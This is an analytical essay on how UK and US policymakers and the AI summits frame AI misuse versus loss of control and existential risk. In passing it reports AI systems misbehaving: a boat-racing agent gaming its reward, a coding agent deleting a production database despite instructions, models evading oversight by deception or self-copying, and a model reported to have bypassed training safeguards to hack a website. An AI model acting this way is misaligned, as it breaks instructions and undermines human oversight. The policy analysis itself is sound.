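# AI misuse in terrorism, crime and war, and existential risk: how policymakers frame the two

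## What do policymakers mean by AI misuse, catastrophe and existential risk?

Governments that make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) worry about two kinds of danger. People can use AI systems to commit crimes, carry out terrorist attacks or wage war. AI systems might also come to act outside human control, which some researchers believe could lead to human extinction. Since 2023, politicians have often raised both dangers together without clearly distinguishing them. The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, on 30 May 2023, doesn't distinguish them either. Its signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

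More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not specify who or what would cause the extinction, so people could sign it whether they feared a terrorist group with an AI-designed virus or a machine that outwits its makers. The comparisons do not identify the cause either, since people start nuclear wars, while a pandemic can begin without anyone intending it.

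The Center deliberately kept the text short because it thought experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, counted "malicious use" among "immediate AI risks" and distinguished it from the risk that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence". The signatories, however, had agreed only to the sentence itself, not to his interpretation of it. In October 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) covered a new appeal for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and this time the backers named loss of human control alongside extinction, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

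### The terms

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of an AI system. Some documents call it "malicious use", including the review that governments started at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists scams, blackmail, political manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons under that heading.

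The meaning of "loss of control" is less settled. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control", with no clear way to regain it. The European Union's Code of Practice for makers of general-purpose models requires only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) applied both definitions to a real incident in which an AI coding system deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The incident meets the European definition but not the other, because people easily regained control. A minister who warns of "loss of control" could therefore mean an incident like this one or human extinction.

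Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety group Apollo Research, instead propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers events that are fairly easy to contain and cost less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US assessment of homeland security threats. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as extinction. They concede that the boundaries are inexact.

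People can lose control of AI even if it does nothing hostile. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for cases where a society relies so heavily on AI to make decisions that human control erodes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that set out to undermine control from accidental cases. One of its accidental cases is a population that depends on AI for so long that it loses survival skills or can no longer agree to switch the systems off.

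Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, recounts an early example in which OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to collect the maximum score by circling endlessly, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. The developers had rewarded the wrong thing, but a system can also learn the wrong behaviour even when the reward is correct. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to fetch a coin from one fixed spot and still went to that spot after researchers moved the coin. Neither experiment harmed anyone. Hadshar sets out the steps by which the existential worry extrapolates from them: some future systems will be highly capable, some of those will have misaligned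 goals, some of the misaligned systems will seek power as a means to their goals, and humanity will permanently lose its power as a result.

Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other, though people often use the terms as synonyms. A chatbot that threatens a user is misaligned, but its operator can still turn it off. An obedient system can escape control because its owner told it to. Stix and colleagues add that malfunctions could also lead to loss of control, even if researchers solved alignment.

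Catastrophic risk is defined by scale. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples. Laws on advanced AI set their own thresholds in deaths or money. Existential risk is the extreme end of that range. Chin and Hadshar both use the philosopher Toby Ord's phrase for it, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which covers extinction as well as a permanent, drastic loss of prospects in which people remain alive. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions and was a catastrophe by any of these measures, but it did not destroy humanity's long-term potential.

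Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a China-based international body, extends the term to leading specialised models and the agents and robots that developers build on them. The report sets no threshold for size or computing power because the frontier changes over time.

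Even the choice of headings can imply whether people or AI systems are responsible for a harm. The World Internet Conference has one category for "misuse and criminal risks", which it considers among the most pressing, and another for "catastrophic and existential risks", which it ties mainly to loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The division suggests that catastrophes come from AI systems rather than from people misusing them, although the spread of dangerous capabilities could include misuse. Chin's list of catastrophic risks, by contrast, starts with people using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and carrying out cyberattacks.

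### Three distinctions and six cases

People debating AI tend to combine three separate questions: whether anyone intends the harm, how far it could spread, and whether it could happen now or only with future systems. They usually treat misuse as deliberate, limited in scale and possible now, and loss of control as unintended, unlimited in scale and far off.

| Case | Does anyone intend the harm? | How large could it get? | Present or future? |
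|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written fraud | Yes | Limited for each victim, though cheap to repeat | Present |
| Cyberattack on a hospital | Yes | Limited, unless the malware spreads | Present |
| Engineered pandemic | Usually, though perhaps not its full extent | No clear upper limit | Possibly near |
| Autonomous weapon that strikes the wrong target | Its user intends an attack, but not this one | Limited, unless the other side retaliates | Present |
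| AI-assisted seizure of power | Yes | Unlimited, if nobody can reverse it | Partly present, mostly future |
| AI system that escapes control | Usually not | Anything from trivial to unlimited | Minor forms present, severe forms future |

Fraud and the hospital attack fit the grouping well. Bengio and colleagues say the use of AI in scams and blackmail is well documented, though there are few systematic figures on how common it is. They also report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

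An engineered pandemic does not fit this division. It is misuse by any definition, but the attackers' intention does not limit the deaths, because a group that wants to kill the people of one city cannot confine a virus to that city. Nor is the threat safely distant. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted biological weapons. That is weaker than evidence that the models would help. Chin, writing in September 2025, knew of no credible claim that a model had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. But a novice would gain a lot from help with the known routes.

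An engineered pandemic could result from loss of control over AI as well as from misuse, and a health ministry would face much the same emergency either way. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for loss-of-control scenarios and found 40, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. Two ended in an engineered pandemic and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, both outcomes that politicians associate with terrorists.

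Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are hard to classify by intent. Suppose a commander uses one in an attack and it hits an ambulance that nobody meant to target. Calling the strike misuse seems wrong if the commander acted lawfully, and calling it loss of control seems exaggerated if the weapon only misidentified the ambulance and then ran out of fuel. The strike might still count as loss of control under the European wording, since the commander could not reliably direct the system. The World Internet Conference avoids the question by excluding military uses.

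A deliberate seizure of power using AI could be existential even if nobody died. A small group might use AI for surveillance, propaganda and the work that officials and soldiers might otherwise refuse to do. If nobody could ever remove that group, humanity would have lost its prospects to misuse. This case is awkward for governments to raise because the culprits might be elected leaders or company executives. AI can already assist with propaganda and surveillance, but a permanent takeover would require far more.

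An escaped AI system is the case people most readily call science fiction, and at the severe end it remains a forecast. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough, but expected the relevant abilities to keep improving. By the end of that year, the systems in use were already newer than the ones they had assessed. The wiped database, a case at the mild end, had happened by the end of 2025. Some people might also want a system to escape. Bengio and colleagues give malice as one motive and, as another, the belief that AI systems should have less human supervision, which might come from emotional attachment to a chatbot. They do not claim to know how many people think this way, or whether such people could bring about an escape. An escape caused in this way would be both misuse and loss of control.

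*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts risks along similar lines. By March 2025 it contained 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications. Of these, 34 per cent were coded as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional; for the other 31 per cent, the intent was unclear in the source. "Intentional" here means an expected result of pursuing a goal, so the label can apply to an AI system as well as to a criminal. "Timing" refers to whether a risk arises before a developer deploys the system (13 per cent) or after (62 per cent, with the rest unclear), so it does not show whether a danger is present or future. The percentages reflect how often people have written about a kind of risk, not how likely it is.

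### Framing

The facts of a case seldom determine its category, so how people classify it depends largely on how a speaker presents it. Many researchers still use the account of framing that the communication scholar Robert Entman gave in *Framing* (1993). He wrote that to frame an issue is to select some aspects of reality and make them more noticeable in order to promote a definition of the problem, a view of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was American news during the cold war, when journalists presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

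Entman also retold an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show how much wording can matter. Subjects chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the experimenters said that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die under it. Entman added that a frame in a text does not guarantee any effect on its readers, who bring frames of their own.

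A text need not do all four things. The 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI describes a problem and begins to suggest a remedy, but it identifies no cause and assigns no blame, which may be partly why the heads of AI companies could sign it.

In talk of "terrorists with AI", the problem is a massacre, and the cause is a hostile person who has acquired a skill that used to take years of training. This framing blames the attacker and treats the AI system as equipment and its developer as, at worst, a careless supplier. It then seems obvious that the state should keep the equipment away from such people. Chin's measures against intentional harm follow this approach: identity checks on customers, detection of malicious users, better security for the models, and rules like those governments apply to other technology with both peaceful and hostile uses.

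Speakers who warn of "AI beyond control" mean a system that nobody can correct or stop, and they trace the problem to how companies build AI. Developers cannot fully predict what a model will do after training, and competition presses them to spend less on safeguards. There may be nobody who intended harm, so these speakers blame the companies that went ahead and the governments that allowed it. Identity checks on customers do not help much when the customer is not the danger. The proposed remedies are alignment research, tight limits on what AI systems are permitted to do, and, in the strongest version, a halt to development, as in the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would not address fraud committed with models already on sale.

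Entman thought that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Framing AI risk only as terrorism gives a minister no reason to inspect a reputable laboratory with a misaligned model. A minister who talks only about AI escaping human control has little to offer a hospital hit by ransomware. Neither frame covers an official who would use AI to stay in office permanently, and neither set of remedies is aimed at him.

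## How did the United Kingdom and the AI summits frame misuse and loss of control?

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Six days earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech at the Royal Society in London about the dangers the summit would discuss. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he first warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. He then said terrorist groups could use it to "spread fear and destruction on an even greater scale", and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. He mentioned loss of control last, saying it might happen through superintelligence in "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

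Every item on the list except the last involves harm caused by people. Sunak read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, which does not specify a cause, straight after his remark about superintelligence. His audience therefore probably heard it as a warning about machines rather than about engineered pandemics.

After the warning, he reassured people that they did not need to be "losing sleep over" this risk and said some experts thought it would never happen. He then switched to the plural, "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", and it's hard to tell whether he meant to include the weapons and the terrorists. He argued for acting because the consequences would be serious and the developers themselves were worried.

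Sunak concluded that the state should test AI models before it passed laws about them. Only the developers were testing their models at the time, and he did not want them "marking their own homework" while they competed to build the best models fastest. He also argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. That argument suits misuse better than loss of control, since intelligence agencies know a good deal about weapons and hostile groups but had no special knowledge of misaligned software. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, though a government can require companies to submit their models for testing without understanding them first. Sunak relied instead on the "privileged access" that companies had already granted. He had put £100 million into a taskforce, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute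 that would examine every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

### What the Bletchley summit covered

The summit's remit was narrower than the institute's. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for participants, covers two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. Its example of misuse is a "bad actor" who uses new AI capabilities in a biological or cyber attack. Officials particularly wanted to combat misuse by "non-state actors", which left out hostile governments. They described loss of control only as risks from advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions", which could cover almost any malfunction.

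The officials grouped misuse and loss of control together because both were most likely to come from the most capable models, regardless of whether anyone intended the harm. Misinformation, bias and mass automation can come from much simpler systems, so the officials left them to domestic policy and to bodies already working on them, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe. They said they did not mean to minimise these harms. They also had a practical reason to be selective, because they planned for only about 100 participants.

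The countries that attended the summit, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. That wording covers both misuse and loss of control. The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential".

Participants were less guarded in the roundtables that day. The UK government published the chairs' notes as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), warning that they were not British policy. The misuse group, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, thought that models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced, made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The group expected this risk to grow as models became more capable and easier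 to obtain. It asked for safeguards, research and joint testing by governments and companies.

Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the group on loss of control. Its members thought people could control current systems fairly easily, because these acted only when prompted by humans and usually failed at long plans. They said current models posed no existential risk, and they did not know whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But they found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". So they treated misuse as a possible cause of existential disaster, whereas Sunak had mentioned extinction only in connection with superintelligence.

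Teo's group saw no present danger but discussed the most drastic remedy of the day, "potentially even a pause in" some aspects of frontier development. Champagne's group did not go that far, although it thought the danger it was discussing had already begun. Framing probably explains this difference better than evidence does, because a pause is an obvious remedy only to people who suspect the technology itself rather than its users. Teo's group also thought a pause would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round it.

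A third group, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, discussed harm to society. It described the risks from "known frontier AI" as an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Here "existential" refers to the survival of institutions and rights, not of humanity. The group wanted governments to address these risks by applying their existing laws on privacy, liability and intellectual property.

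The UK government's account of the whole event, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), calls the threat to democracy "urgent" rather than "existential", and its list of eight more ambitious policies for later summits does not include a pause. The list does include proposals from several participants to make voluntary commitments legally binding, and from others to sometimes require developers to prove a model safe before releasing it. In practice, the summit produced a milder agreement by companies to support independent testing of their next models. Participants barely discussed military AI, which the British chair left to a separate series of summits.

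### How analysts and the House of Lords ranked the threats

Sunak published three papers on AI risk with his speech and said they contained "a stark warning". The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, the one that drew on intelligence assessments, ranked the risks in a different order from his. It put digital threats such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images first, for both likelihood and impact. It forecast that risks to politics and society, mainly from manipulation and deception, would become just as significant by 2025. Physical risks came third.

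Sunak mentioned instructions for weapons first in his speech, but they come last among the six main risks in the analysts' paper. The analysts thought AI could help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment and planning, but judged it "almost certain" that the need for physical supplies would still hold back sophisticated attacks. Loss of control isn't one of the six risks. Much of the difference arises because the analysts looked only about 18 months ahead, while Sunak set no time limit. Still, anyone who heard the speech without reading the paper would have got the wrong idea of what worried the analysts most.

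Another of the three, a discussion paper called *Frontier AI*, names as an "overarching risk" that people would lose trust in AI, which would "permanently deny us and future generations" its benefits. This resembles Ord's definition of an existential risk, except that the loss comes from using too little AI. The paper did not represent government policy, but Sunak showed the same wish to protect the technology's reputation throughout his speech.

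Three months after the summit, the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, assessed the size and timing of AI's dangers in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The report uses the scale from the government's National Risk Register, on which a catastrophe means more than 1,000 deaths or economic damage in the tens of billions of pounds. The committee expected cyberattacks, terrorism, synthetic child abuse images and disinformation to cause harm no worse than "moderate" over the next three years, a level that covers up to 200 deaths. For comparison, it noted that terrorism killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021.

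The committee's catastrophic risks include deliberate attacks, such as the release of a biological or chemical agent with a model's help, and accidents, such as the sudden failure of a model that helps run the water or electricity supply. The members thought such catastrophes unlikely within three years but would not rule them out. They were more troubled that one would come without warning. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told them that there were no agreed warning indicators, although such indicators existed for pandemics.

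They treated existential risk as a separate category and described it as a loss of human control, through either gradual reliance on AI or misalignment. They called concerns about it "exaggerated", but their witnesses disagreed with each other. Phil Blunsom of the AI company Cohere did not see a strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought such models were "a piece of the puzzle" and could not yet make and carry out long-term plans. He could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to give them that ability.

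The committee judged it "highly likely" that no existential disaster would happen within ten years. On the probability scale that government analysts use, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent, which would leave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of disaster in that period. Nobody who believed that figure would call the concern exaggerated. Elsewhere the committee called the chance "remote", which on the same scale means 5 per cent at most. The members probably did not intend such precision. A summary for the public in UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* left out these degrees of confidence and said that "a robot apocalypse is not likely".

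The members also thought the government had moved "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", and they traced the change through its institutions. In April 2023 ministers had asked their new taskforce to encourage the use of safe models and build British expertise. They renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, while work on using AI in public services went back to the science department. During the same months they disbanded the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had both advised on the wider benefits of AI.

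The institute expected to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade. Only 13.4 per cent of its £35.5 million for 2023–24 was for running costs such as salaries, and the rest was capital spending. McLean defended the government's work as balanced, whatever the rhetoric. Ian Hogarth, who had led the taskforce, said the national security problems were urgent and had to come first. The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, admitted that the tone had veered between innovation and risk. The committee wanted more attention to commercial opportunities and near-term harm, and asked for the institute's advisers to include ethicists and social scientists.

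The same committee wanted tougher rules than Sunak did, although he had taken the risk of extinction more seriously. It asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models and thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

### The summits after Bletchley

The Seoul summit in May 2024 again covered both misuse and loss of control. In their closing statement, ministers described severe risks from frontier AI, such as a model helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Sixteen companies also promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These promises were more specific than anything agreed at Bletchley, but they were still voluntary.

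None of the later hosts kept "safety" in the summit's name. France called its meeting in Paris in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest. Some of the subjects that British officials had left to other forums in 2023 became central. Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement. Britain objected partly because the statement did not deal adequately with national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech at the summit to attack excessive regulation. India organised its AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, around the themes of people, planet and progress, and gave safety one of seven working groups.

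The scientific review that began at Bletchley has kept loss of control on the agenda more reliably than the summits have. Sunak had proposed an expert panel modelled on the one for climate change, and the review's first full edition had 100 contributing experts and advisers from 30 countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Britain still helps run the review through its AI Security Institute, which shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

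The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, has three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society, such as those on jobs and human autonomy. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. This presents it as the severe end of an engineering problem, which is easier for a cautious government to accept than a category called existential risk, but may also be easier to overlook. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026), a summary for security professionals, led with deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks.

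### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They closely follow Sunak's list but omit loss of control, which Sunak had also raised.

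Along with the change of name, the UK government announced a criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that the team's subjects included the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the written statement to the Commons that Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces.

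Trade reporters disagreed about what the institute's new name and remit meant. According to eWeek, the government now put national security ahead of wider social harms. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described an expansion from "the more existential risks" to include fraud and child sexual abuse. Both were partly right, because the institute took on crime but dropped bias and misinformation, which Sunak had promised in 2023 that it would examine.

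Kyle insisted that the AI Security Institute's work "won't change", and for loss of control this was largely true. Ministers no longer cited research on loss of control to explain the institute's name, but they still funded it. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still describes it as "dedicated to AI safety and security research", and its researchers continued to test how well models act without human help. In July 2025 the institute opened the Alignment Project, which started with about £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI systems under human control.

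### Britain at the end of 2026

Loss of control reappeared in the government's spending plans in autumn 2026, after a series of incidents. It emerged in September that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The chancellor, John Healey, presented his Budget six days later.

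These are the main sums for AI security, from techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), written by the industry's trade association, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026):

| Item | Money | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Biological threats |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Misuse and loss of control |
| Real-time vulnerability centre | £70 million | Cyberattacks |
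| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Cyberattacks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | "Rogue agentic incidents" |

The last item is for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. In 2023 Sunak mentioned loss of control as a remote possibility at the end of a list. Three years later, ministers were funding a unit to investigate rogue agents, although an agent that hacks a website is a much smaller threat than one that nobody can ever stop. The £40 million is about a quarter of the sum for biosecurity.

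Ministers continued to speak mostly about attackers. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promises protection from "hostile threats", and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, talks of staying ahead of people "who seek to use AI to do us harm". The Treasury also set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, a subject excluded from the Bletchley summit.

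The institute still could not require a company to show it anything. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, but notes that it depends on developers' goodwill and that its access has been under threat. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. The institute has to stay on good terms with companies that new laws would constrain.

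The biosecurity initiative similarly depends on AI companies. According to techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide it with up to £200 million in model access and credits, which is more than the government is putting in.

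## How has the US federal government framed the two?

In May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, a US Senate subcommittee began a series of hearings on rules for AI. Its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened the first hearing by playing a clone of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. He listed harms people were already causing with AI, including fraud, harassment and disinformation. His "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

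Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman did not correct him, but talked about employment and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told them what was. Altman answered that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that this "could happen a lot of different ways", but he again did not explain his remark about humanity's existence.

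John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, "intentionally or unintentionally", to kill everyone, and to name the rules they would make. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and tests that a model would have to pass before release. Although Kennedy had asked about people misusing AI, Altman's example was a test for danger from the model itself, namely whether it could copy itself and escape "into the wild".

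Altman later told another senator that he wanted licences for the far more powerful systems he expected in future, not for the models of 2023. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI. Her approach would work for fraud or election advertising, but not for a model that copied itself during training, because there would not yet be any use to regulate.

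### The July hearing

Bioweapons were much more prominent on 25 July, when the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The record is also in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) series. Amodei said that bias and misinformation were already present, that misuse of AI's scientific skills would come next, and that autonomous models might threaten humanity in the long term. He spent his opening remarks on misuse because of its "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

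Anthropic had spent six months studying biology with outside specialists. Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools could already supply some of it, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from those tools, he saw a substantial risk that the ones he expected in two to three years would supply all of it.

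Bengio divided severe risks by intent, into misuse and misalignment. He gave governments four things to work on: who has access to powerful systems, how well aligned the systems are, how capable they are, and how much they can affect the world. Restricting access mostly helps with misuse, and improving alignment mostly helps with misalignment. Limiting systems' capabilities or their effects on the world would help with both.

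Russell had spent most of the previous decade working on how to keep control of machines more powerful than people. He wanted a mandatory "kill switch" for systems that broke into other computers or copied themselves. He also wanted the government to recall any system that broke the rules, whether it had defamed somebody or helped terrorists build a biological weapon. He thus treated both misuse and loss of control as product defects for which the maker was responsible. He argued that the threat of a recall would give companies a strong reason to find out how their systems worked.

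Blumenthal conflated the two dangers by applying Amodei's timetable for misuse to superhuman AI. He imagined superhuman AI as a system that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus", decide that Joe Biden should not be president again, or poison Washington's water supply. He told the witnesses that they all seemed to think such AI was perhaps only a couple of years away, which they had not said. An uncontrolled AI system might use a virus, but Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for people misusing biology. Amodei replied that truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio said they could be a few years or a couple of decades away.

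The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, feared the companies and said the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic and about Chinese components, and he was more interested in who owned the technology than in whether terrorists might misuse it or it might cause harm on its own.

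The hearings did not lead to a federal law on advanced AI, although Blumenthal and Hawley later drafted one. The only obligations at the time were promises seven companies had made at the White House four days before the July hearing. The companies had agreed to test their models for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and for the ability to self-replicate. Blumenthal welcomed the promises but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

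### Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 and turned some of those promises into duties. Its opening section warns of "irresponsible use", which suggests that the danger lies with people. The legal definition further down is broader. A "dual-use foundation model" was a large general-purpose model that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of how a model might do so:

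- It could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear).
- It could enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- It could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model met the same test whether it posed a risk of terrorism, cyberattack or loss of control, even if its developer had added safeguards. The wording on human control doesn't specify who evades it, so it fits a model that deceives its own developers, and arguably also one that helps a trader hide deals from a regulator. The drafters probably had the first case in mind, because they also asked companies for any test results on self-replication.

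Officials could not easily tell in advance which models met the definition, so they used computing power as a stand-in. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the model from theft, and what its safety tests had found, whatever the model could do. Officials therefore did not have to decide whether to worry more about terrorists or rogue software. But the order included special rules for biology and nothing comparable for loss of control. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and the order told agencies to require the researchers they funded to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders.

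The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The act allowed Biden to demand information, but the order created no licences and gave no official the power to stop a model's release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not completed the rule when Biden left office. Government testing was voluntary for companies, so the department's new US AI Safety Institute had to reach agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to see their models before release.

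### The 2024 framework on extreme risks

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) proposed stricter rules for fewer dangers. Their *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks* covers AI that could help somebody develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators feared its use by foreign adversaries, terrorists and less sophisticated "bad actors". The framework's four extreme risks do not include loss of control.

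The senators used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order, which had required only reports. Their proposal would have required developers to notify the government, build in safeguards against the four risks, and get a licence before releasing a covered model. Sellers of the most powerful computing hardware would also have had to check their customers.

Suppose a developer had trained a very large model that deceived its testers but was useless for making weapons. The deception alone could have brought the model within the definition in Biden's order. The senators' framework would have required a licence because of the model's size, but the decision to grant one would have depended on the four weapons risks. A rule about weapons capability might still have given some protection against a rogue system, since a model that cannot design a virus cannot use one on its own initiative.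 But the rule would not have covered a system merely for being hard to switch off.

The narrower scope probably made it easier for the four senators to agree, because Republicans who distrusted talk of AI safety could support measures against terrorists and China. In December 2024 the four and a fifth colleague turned their ideas into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Congress did not vote on it before the session ended in January 2025, so the framework imposed no duties.

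### From safety to dominance

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the definition and the reporting duty. Three days later he signed an order that made American "dominance" in AI the aim of federal policy and called for a plan to achieve it.

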